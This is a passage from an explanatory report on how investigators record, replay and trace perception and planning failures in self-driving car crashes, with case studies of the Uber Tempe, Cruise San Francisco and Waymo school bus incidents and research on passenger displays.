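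Some cars may have no such list to save. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that engineers can trace errors more easily through a chain of separate modules than through an end-to-end model. Tesla's driving network, for example, can run on the road without its object outputs. For a car like that, the raw sensor data and the network itself are almost the only evidence of what it perceived.

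### Why a replay can differ from the original run

An investigator can attempt a replay by running the recorded sensor data through the vehicle's software again. The result may not match what happened on the road, even if the data and software are both complete.

One reason is that computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order can vary between runs or between chip models. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a pixel's label from "person" to "pole" if the probabilities are 0.4501 and 0.4500.

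Timing probably matters more. The programs in a car run at the same time, and when the computer is busy, a camera frame can arrive late or the software can skip it. A replay on an idle office computer may process every frame and find a pedestrian that the car missed. To reproduce the delay, the record has to include both when the camera took the picture and when each program received its data.

The software also uses information from earlier moments. A tracker that has followed Molly for ten seconds has an estimate of her speed, but a replay that begins seven seconds before the crash starts with an empty tracker. The record must therefore either start earlier or include a copy of the tracker's memory. Even the order in which the planner receives the objects can matter, as it did for PlanT 2.0.

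A recorder should keep the original outputs as well as the sensor data, so that investigators can check whether a replay matches the original run. If the car recorded "pole" and the replay also produces "pole" at the same moment and with nearly the same probability, a heatmap from the replay is probably a fair guide to the original run. If the replay produces "person" instead, the heatmap explains an output that the car didn't produce on the road.

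A faithful replay alone cannot show investigators what would have happened with different software. If the new software had braked two seconds earlier, the car would have been further back from then on, but the recorded images show the view from its original position. Investigators need a simulator that can redraw the scene from the new position.

### How much space it takes

The size of a record depends heavily on what it contains. Suppose a recorder keeps 14 seconds of video from one camera, at the resolution of a Cityscapes image and 10 frames per second. The software also lists 100 objects in each frame and uses 100 bytes to describe each.

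| What the recorder keeps | Size for 14 seconds |
|---|---|
| Object list | 1.4 MB |
| Object list with the probabilities of all 19 classes for each object | 2.5 MB |
| Segmentation map, with one class per pixel | 294 MB |
| Uncompressed images | 881 MB |
| Scores for all 19 classes at every pixel | 22 GB |

The images take up about 630 times as much space as the object list. Adding every class probability to the list takes only about 1 MB more, so there is little reason to discard the runner-up label. The scores at every pixel take up 25 times as much space as the image they were computed from. Storing the image and the network and recomputing the scores therefore takes much less space, provided that the replay is reliable.

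With eight such cameras, 14 seconds of images take up about 7 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card, but an hour takes up about 1.8 TB. Video compression greatly reduces the size but alters the pixels, so the replay gets a slightly different input. A car that keeps uncompressed images will usually have to overwrite old data and save only a short window around an event, so it needs a signal that an event has happened.

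### What the recorders hold

The conventional event data recorder is poorly suited to Molly's case. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, say that it typically records only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian may leave no record. It may also omit the details that the survey's respondents most expected a car to record. *UN R160* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposed amendment to the UN rule on these recorders that would put the date, time and location of an event, and the vehicle's identification number, outside the rule's scope.

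Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* summarises, would extend these recorders to collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. GlobalAutoRegs lists transition dates for it from 2031 to 2033.

Automated vehicles can also carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs what the driving software did. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already requires one. Chen and Hynd compare the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. Its time-stamped flags show, for example, whether the software was in control, prompted a person to take over, or detected a collision or severe fault. The flags can establish who was driving, and therefore who is liable, but they alone can't show whether the software mistook Molly for a pole.

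The ITU presented the Molly problem to UN vehicle regulators in September 2020 and suggested that both kinds of recorder collect more data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Update on the ITU focus group "AI4AD" related activities* (2020). The UN moved in that direction on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are in two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle rules.

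Besides flags, the DSSAD in these rules stores a time series when an event such as a collision triggers it, including the vehicle's movement and sensor information (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In February 2026 the group drafting the recording requirements approved definitions for "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026). By April it had also agreed to make camera images mandatory, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it (wording in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The regulators amended the recording specifications again before the vote in June, but the images are very probably in the final text.

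At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 97 metres in 7 seconds, so the images would often show when a pedestrian first came into view. An investigator could at least check whether a van had blocked the view. Images alone wouldn't be enough for a full replay if the car also relies on lidar and radar.

The recorder's trigger is a weak point. A child's weight barely slows a car, so software that failed to detect Molly before the collision may also fail to detect the impact. If nothing triggers the recorder, it may save no images. According to the ITU report, the car's ability to detect that an incident has occurred is a critical aspect of the Molly problem.

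With a more sensitive trigger, ordinary hard braking would fill the memory. The industry associations OICA (manufacturers) and CLEPA (suppliers) made this objection for heavy vehicles in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). Near misses are even harder to define, and the UN group has left them to a second phase of its work.

The manufacturer's own log may be the fullest record. It can hold the raw sensor data, the outputs of each network, the planner's inputs and the software version, because engineers need them to find faults. But beyond the required data, the company largely decides what to log and how long to keep it, so an investigator may find a complete record from one company's car and very little from another's.

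### Who must report, and who may see the data

In the United States, the main federal duty is to report crashes, under a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the current version, which names 106 companies. They must report a crash if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed a tow. Less serious crashes of these systems, such as those with expected damage above $1,000, go into monthly reports.

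The company would therefore have to report hitting Molly within five days of learning about it. The report contains what NHTSA calls "basic information", enough to identify crashes that deserve follow-up. Its fields include the vehicle's movement before the crash, a written narrative and whether further data are available. NHTSA estimates that a company needs two hours to prepare a report, which is too little time to analyse the perception software. The regulator can later demand more information under its general powers, but the data may not exist because the order doesn't require cars to record anything.

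NHTSA trimmed the form and the reporting rules in its latest revision to reduce the burden on companies. After receiving fourteen comments, it asked the White House budget office to reinstate the agency's approval to collect the reports for another three years, according to the US Department of Transportation.

The UN rules treat access to the data mainly as an engineering matter. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, says that the DSSAD must resist tampering and provide its data in standard formats, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that people must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the car or elsewhere. National law has to settle who may use that interface,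 so a passenger's family could still lack the right to see the data.

The global regulation, which the United States helped draft, doesn't automatically become US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can notify the UN in writing if it finds it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration is instead developing its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

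In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation, which the government was still preparing when Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025. They said it was essential to have a clear, tested specification of the data to be recorded before the cars go into service, since inspectors can't recover what a car never stored. China's mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026.

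The US order requires companies to report events, not perception outputs. The UN rules also cover images and detected objects, but as Sidley and GlobalAutoRegs describe them, they don't require the car to store the reasons for what it detected and did. An investigator might learn from the manufacturer's "interpretive information" that code 7 stands for "pedestrian", but not why the network output code 7.

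Some researchers want cars to store the reasons for their actions too. In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021), Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues imagine an automated car and another car colliding, with no witnesses, as both turn left at a junction. They argue that if the automated car had saved an explanation with each action, investigators could work out which car made the wrong decision.

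This would help only if the explanations were faithful, and most of the written reasoning tested in *CausalDriveBench* was not. A log could contain "yielding to the oncoming car" when the self-driving car wasn't yielding, and a court might well believe it. Storing sensor data and class probabilities is a better use of the space, because investigators can later apply several explanation methods to them and check whether the results agree.

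### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Manufacturers don't oppose recording itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the companies selling cars in the United States, supported the UN regulation but warned that it could put confidential business information and personal privacy at risk. It also objected to reporting the same crash twice under different rules, and to a "medical attention" threshold, which could cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It wants the thresholds to match those of the US order. CLEPA, which represents suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requirements to keep excessive or non-essential data would needlessly increase cloud bills.

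The objection about cost is reasonable for long recordings from a whole fleet, but weak for a few seconds around a collision and weaker still for the extra megabyte of class probabilities. Buyers may not demand better recorders, either. In a separate survey that the ITU report describes, people strongly preferred cars that record accidents, but were less willing to pay for the equipment. The report says this suggests that the market alone might not provide it and that regulation might be needed.

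Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, because a replay needs the network, which may be a company's most valuable property. The company could preserve the evidence and still control who handles the network by running the replay on its own computers while an inspector watches. At the time of the crash, the car could store a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. The inspector could use it to check that the replay runs the same software. The inspector would still depend on the company's engineers to set up the replay correctly, which is another reason to compare its results with the original outputs.

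The main privacy concerns are that a car's cameras film bystanders who never agreed to it and that a record of its trips can reveal where its passengers live. Saving only a short window around a collision leaves out most of this material. Blurring faces in the remaining images would protect bystanders, but it would change the pixels that the network used to recognise them, so an investigator would need controlled access to the originals.

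## How investigators trace a misread scene

An investigator who has the recordings works back from the collision to the first point where the software's version of the scene differed from the real one. The investigator also has to show that this error led to the crash, because driving software makes small errors on ordinary trips too.

### Five steps and four kinds of failure

A sound investigation has five steps:

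1. Build a timeline. Put the sensor data, labels, predicted paths, plans and brake commands on one clock, counted back from the impact.
2. Establish what was really there, using evidence other than the software's labels, such as video, damage and measurements at the site.
3. Compare the two, and find the first stage that produced a wrong output from good enough input.
4. Correct that one output in a replay and leave everything else alone.
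5. Check whether the crash still happens. If it does, the error was either harmless or not the only one that could cause the crash.

The third step sorts failures into four kinds, and each needs a different test:

| Failure | What the record shows | What to change in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | No usable pixels, laser points or radar return from the object | Add the missing sensor data |
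| Sensed but mislabelled | Good data, wrong class | The label |
| Labelled but badly tracked | Right class, but a wrong position, speed or predicted path | The track |
| Understood but badly acted on | Right object and path, but a late or wrong manoeuvre | The planning rule |

One crash can involve several of these, and correcting the earliest error may not prevent it.

### Tempe: nine changes in under six seconds

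On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, and an Uber employee was supervising it from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest public account of a self-driving car misreading a scene.

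The software didn't rely on camera segmentation alone. It combined lidar, radar and cameras to detect whole objects, and classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and used it to build this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays still |
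| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software never labelled her "pedestrian". It also did not predict that she would be fully in the car's way until the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

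The unstable labels led to bad predictions because of two design rules. The first assigned each object a goal based on its label. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. The second rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

Suppose the software measures a woman's distance from the car's path every half second and gets 6.0, 5.3 and 4.6 metres. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If her label changes at the third measurement, the software keeps only that measurement and can't calculate her speed from it.

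Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had held just long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted movement along the lane because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB says the design didn't consider jaywalkers.

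### The lost second, and the people in charge

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a third rule delayed its response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they programmed the car to wait one second before responding whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that came on faster than a set limit. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her to do so.

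When that second ended, braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision. The software was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Based on a rough estimate from the report's figures, this planning rule probably made the outcome much worse, even after all the earlier errors. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second period began. Police calculated that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour instead of 39.

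Two other parts of the record could have misled a careless investigator. The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency because it was preparing for a right turn on its planned route, but this looks like a late reaction to the woman. The video makes her seem to step out of the dark, because she appears in it only about two seconds before impact. But when police repeated the approach at night with an officer standing in for her, the officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres).

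The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before it.

The report says Uber also contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had no safety division and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Other factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

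### Two reruns of the same crash

After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber said the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

Uber's rerun of the crash with its new software is useful evidence that better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, dropped the one-second delay and included other changes. To find out which one mattered, Uber would have had to rerun the crash several times, making only one change to the old software each time. The result also came from the company under investigation.

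Volvo ran a different test, simulating how its own disabled braking system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But the result supports the finding that Uber had removed a layer of protection, and it doesn't depend on knowing why Uber's software mislabelled her.

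### San Francisco: a side impact that wasn't

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Most of the published evidence comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator. The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline and drew different lessons from it.

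The woman was crossing against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her in the lane next to the Cruise car's, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Until then the Cruise software had labelled and tracked her correctly for more than half a minute. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

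After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It braked 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected something in the space ahead, and the self-driving car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

The next error caused the dragging. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane. From this poor track, the software calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane.

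The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until the software detected an unusual difference in how the wheels were turning and stopped the car. One of the car's cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time.

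A flickering label contributed to the crash in Tempe, but Exponent concluded that this one didn't contribute to the car's second movement, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The error in her position mattered instead. If an investigator replayed the crash with the label "pedestrian" in every frame but the same faulty position, the car should still record a side impact and drive on.

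### Could the Cruise car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the woman. She was just landing in its lane at that point. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver couldn't have avoided her, and wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

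Koopman disagrees and argues that the software missed several warnings before she landed there. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. It then kept driving past a pedestrian who had stopped in front of moving traffic.

Koopman is probably right about the physics. The Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 miles per hour when the Nissan hit the woman, and Exponent puts the braking time from about that speed at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A car that took a full second to react would still have stopped about 0.7 seconds before the actual time of impact, well short of her. The data can't show whether engineers should have designed the car to expect such an event. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also suggests a simple way to prevent the dragging, whatever the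 software had detected: after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

Outsiders can't repeat Exponent's analysis. Its consultants spent several days at Cruise going through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, but much of what they published is redacted. They also say they didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

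Cruise's conduct shows why investigators shouldn't depend on one party for the timeline. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to let the video "speak for itself" and didn't point out the dragging. The firm also found that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

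### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus, passing close to children getting off.

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for school buses, but the software also had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

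If this account is right, the software recognised the bus but mispredicted what it would do and wrongly ranked "don't block it" above "stay stopped". A heatmap for the label "bus" would have shown nothing wrong. The recall report gives the cause in a few sentences, without a timeline of labels and predictions like the one for Tempe, so readers can't check Waymo's explanation.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents in that city alone, according to an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The district also reported five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

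Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026, and hadn't determined their cause as of September. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also reports that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public.

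Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 10 a month to 3. Even a few later incidents, though, would show that the fix didn't solve the whole problem.

The cause of the later incidents is also unknown. The original fault may have survived in some situations, or a different one may have produced the same behaviour. For instance, the software might have failed to detect a stop arm, which Vassilev and colleagues give as an example of a stop sign that appears unexpectedly. To find out which happened, investigators need the labels and predictions from each incident. If the record shows that the software detected the arm and still drove on, they should look at the planner.

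### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

NHTSA's engineers would want to make a Waymo car pass a bus again in a simulator, and they would also want to know what would have kept it still. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, show that these tasks can have different answers. They define two kinds of explanation for a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles:

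- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that causes the same crash when every other obstacle is gone.
- A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene stops that crash from happening.

Both sets must be minimal, which means that no smaller part of the set would do the same job.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on their own reproduce the crash, so they are a sufficient explanation. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so that pair is a necessary explanation, although the pair alone wouldn't cause the crash.

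Checking every possible set takes too long, so Yaacov and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, run the simulation again and note which removals change the outcome.
2. Give each obstacle a "responsibility" of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest successful group that contains it. An obstacle that works only as part of a pair gets 1/2.
3. Remove obstacles from the full scene in order of responsibility until the outcome changes.
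4. Put back any obstacles that turn out not to be needed.

The tests used two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, and 15 types of track with 15 to 19 obstacles. The method was not allowed to remove the obstacle that the car had hit, since that would be a trivial answer. The shortcut always needed fewer simulation runs than a search that started with the smallest sets and worked up, but the reduction varied widely. In one LiteRacer setting the number of runs fell from 447 to 97, while in one MetaDrive setting it fell only from 340 to 324.

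They also used the necessary explanations to generate counterfactuals, moving only the obstacles in those sets until the car no longer crashed. With 400 runs per case, this succeeded more often in MetaDrive than random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing examples. In LiteRacer, random search also succeeded every time, but it made larger changes. On one MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random search.

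These results come from simulated cars and obstacles that an experimenter can remove independently. In a real scene, removing one object can affect the others. Removing the Nissan from the San Francisco crash, for example, would also change where the woman went. The definition also has a gap because it treats a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so an investigator would have to check that a proposed remedy doesn't just replace one crash with another.

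The distinction is still useful for faults in software. According to Exponent, the Cruise car drove on because its software wrongly recorded a side impact and because its map had the lane edge in the wrong place. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so each was necessary and neither was sufficient alone. Exponent called the first the "root cause" and the second a "contributing factor", but asking what would have prevented the movement gives no reason to rank them that way.

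### Is there a job for attribution maps?

The investigators of these cases describe methods other than attribution maps. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* relies on logs, a playback of sensor data and Uber's rerun. Neither it nor Waymo's recall report mentions attribution maps. Exponent lists documents, interviews, video analysis and the frame-by-frame review, but because of redactions we can't know everything it examined.

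These cases support the view that logs, replay and tests are enough. The Tempe investigators never explained why the lidar data looked like a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next, and they didn't need to, because the log showed the label changing and the design showed how each change affected the predicted path. In San Francisco, a heatmap for "pedestrian" would have explained an error that didn't cause the dragging.

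Attribution maps are also easier to attack in court, because a hostile expert could choose another region, class or baseline and get a different map. A log entry with the label "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds is much harder to dispute.

But logs don't show why the software chose a label, which engineers sometimes need to know. Uber's engineers could stop their software from discarding the woman's history without knowing why it mislabelled her. To fix the label, they would need to know whether the bicycle, her position in the road or the sparse laser points caused the error. An attribution map could suggest which of these to test first. They could then, for example, remove the bicycle from the recorded data and see whether the label changed to "pedestrian".

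Maps would be more useful for an end-to-end model, which may produce no labels or predicted paths to log. Even with such a model, an investigator should treat a map as a lead to test in a replay. A crash report shouldn't list a finding as a cause if it depends on the map alone.

### Why attribution can't assign blame

Suppose a perfectly faithful map shows that the bicycle contributed 60 percent of the score for the label "bicycle" in Tempe. That percentage describes how the network computed the score, not anyone's share of legal blame, which depends on what people had a duty to do, what they could have foreseen and whether their failure caused the harm.

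Most of the conduct in question happened outside the network. No heatmap of the road could show that the operator was looking down, that Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, or that a manager had approved having only one operator in the car. In San Francisco, the prediction model had predicted that the woman would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman argues that the car may have broken that law by speeding up. An attribution could show what led to the prediction, but a court would have to decide whether the company was entitled to rely on that prediction.

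The NTSB deliberately doesn't assign fault, even after a complete technical investigation. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so lawyers have to prove what happened with other evidence, which may include the recordings the NTSB used.

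## What passengers are shown and told

During the ride, passengers have the view through the window and whatever the company shows on a screen or plays through the speakers. They can't replay a scene or search a log. What they see and hear doesn't have to match what the driving software used.

### Pictures, colours and words

A simplified scene redraws the street on a screen from the software's list of objects. A lorry becomes a plain box in about the right place. The drawing uses each object's class, position and size from the perception software, and the designer may add the car's planned path from the planner. The scene leaves out the camera image, each object's second-ranked label and any sign of which object mattered to the car's decision. A designer can keep an object on the screen while its label flickers, which makes the picture steadier but hides the software's uncertainty.

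Coloured labels over the real view come directly from the segmentation map. Passengers can check them against the street, and if a pedestrian has no colour, the software may have missed her. A simplified scene would omit her entirely, and passengers would have to compare the screen with the view through the window to notice. The coloured view doesn't show distance, speed or the car's plan, and the segmentation map doesn't explain why the car made a manoeuvre.

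A spoken or written reason, such as "slowing for a cyclist", is the easiest to understand, but passengers can't tell where it came from. An engineer may have written the sentence in advance and linked it to an event in the planner. A network may have derived it from the planner's internal numbers, or a language model may have generated it from the camera image. The words would be the same in all three cases and would leave out nearly everything else in the scene.

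Speech also reaches passengers who can't see a screen. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) tested three amounts of spoken information with sighted and visually impaired participants. Average trust was higher with a medium amount (3.97) than with the least (3.10), but the largest amount didn't raise it further (3.94).

### Colouring in the street

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021), Colley, Eder and colleagues ran an early direct test of showing passengers the segmentation itself. They first looked for a standard way to colour it. Of the 157 papers they analysed, 50 contained an example image. These images had no common colour scheme, though most leaned towards the colours of Cityscapes.

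In the first study, 32 people watched five videos of the same simulated city ride, each about 50 seconds long. One video had no display. The others showed coloured objects either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard or in augmented reality on the windscreen and side windows. Each display had one version that coloured only moving objects, such as pedestrians and cars, and another that also coloured signposts.

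For the second study, the researchers filmed a real ride through the centre of Ulm, Germany, with a phone and ran the video through Panoptic-DeepLab, a leading segmentation network at the time. Another 41 people watched the ride with and without the full windscreen colouring. The table gives average ratings from both studies.

| Study | Rating | No display | Full tablet version | Full windscreen version |
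|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ride | Trust | 4.29 | 4.65 | 5.17 |
| | Situation awareness | 16.25 | 16.94 | 19.56 |
| Real video | Trust | 3.31 | Not tested | 3.32 |
| | Situation awareness | 16.61 | Not tested | 21.02 |

In the simulation, the full windscreen version scored significantly higher than the full tablet version on both situation awareness and trust. It also scored significantly higher than no display on situation awareness, but the difference in trust fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Participants found the tablet versions more mentally demanding than the windscreen versions, probably because they had to match a small picture to the street outside.

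The car drove the same way in all five videos, but people thought it was better at recognising signposts when the windscreen coloured them. That belief was reasonable in the simulation, where the software coloured every object perfectly. The real network made mistakes, and its colours flickered. Colley and colleagues left the flicker in to show people when the software was uncertain.

With the real footage, situation awareness still rose clearly, but average trust didn't change. One participant wrote that the colours "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works", and admitted trusting the car too much without them. The display seems to have calibrated this person's trust as the researchers hoped. But on average, participants rated the car's recognition higher with the colours than without.

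The situation awareness scores are also weaker evidence than they sound, because participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. Nobody tested whether they knew where the cyclist was or could predict the car's next move. Even a viewer who studied every flicker would have learned only about Panoptic-DeepLab, which did not drive the car in the video.

### Later tests, on video and on the road

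Later studies also covered the next stages of the driving software, prediction and planning. A 2022 follow-up with 216 people, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, again used video of a real ride. Participants rated the displays of predictions worse, and the results suggested that people trusted automated vehicles too much.

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, ran a simulation with 280 people and a study with 238 people that used video from a real prototype. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing where other road users were likely to go made people feel safer. The evidence on showing predictions is mixed. Showing the planned path has more consistent support, perhaps because nervous passengers are most likely to wonder what the car is about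 to do.

People watching a video at home know they can't get hurt. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) instead tested displays in actual vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passenger's view. They compared showing what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, and both, either all the time or only in risky moments. Showing what the vehicle perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons. They also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which could help passengers who feel overwhelmed.

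This is the best support for Colley and colleagues' original idea, because the passengers were on a real road. It also differs from the Ulm study, where trust did not change. The two studies used different displays, so the difference may come from the graphics as much as from the road.

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) let software adapt the display to each person rather than keep looking for one best design. The display had 16 settings, such as how transparent the colours were and whether to show the segmentation. In the adaptive versions, a participant watched a ride and rated the display, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose the next design. This repeated for up to 20 rounds on the first day. Other participants designed their own display, used one that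 experts had designed, or had none.

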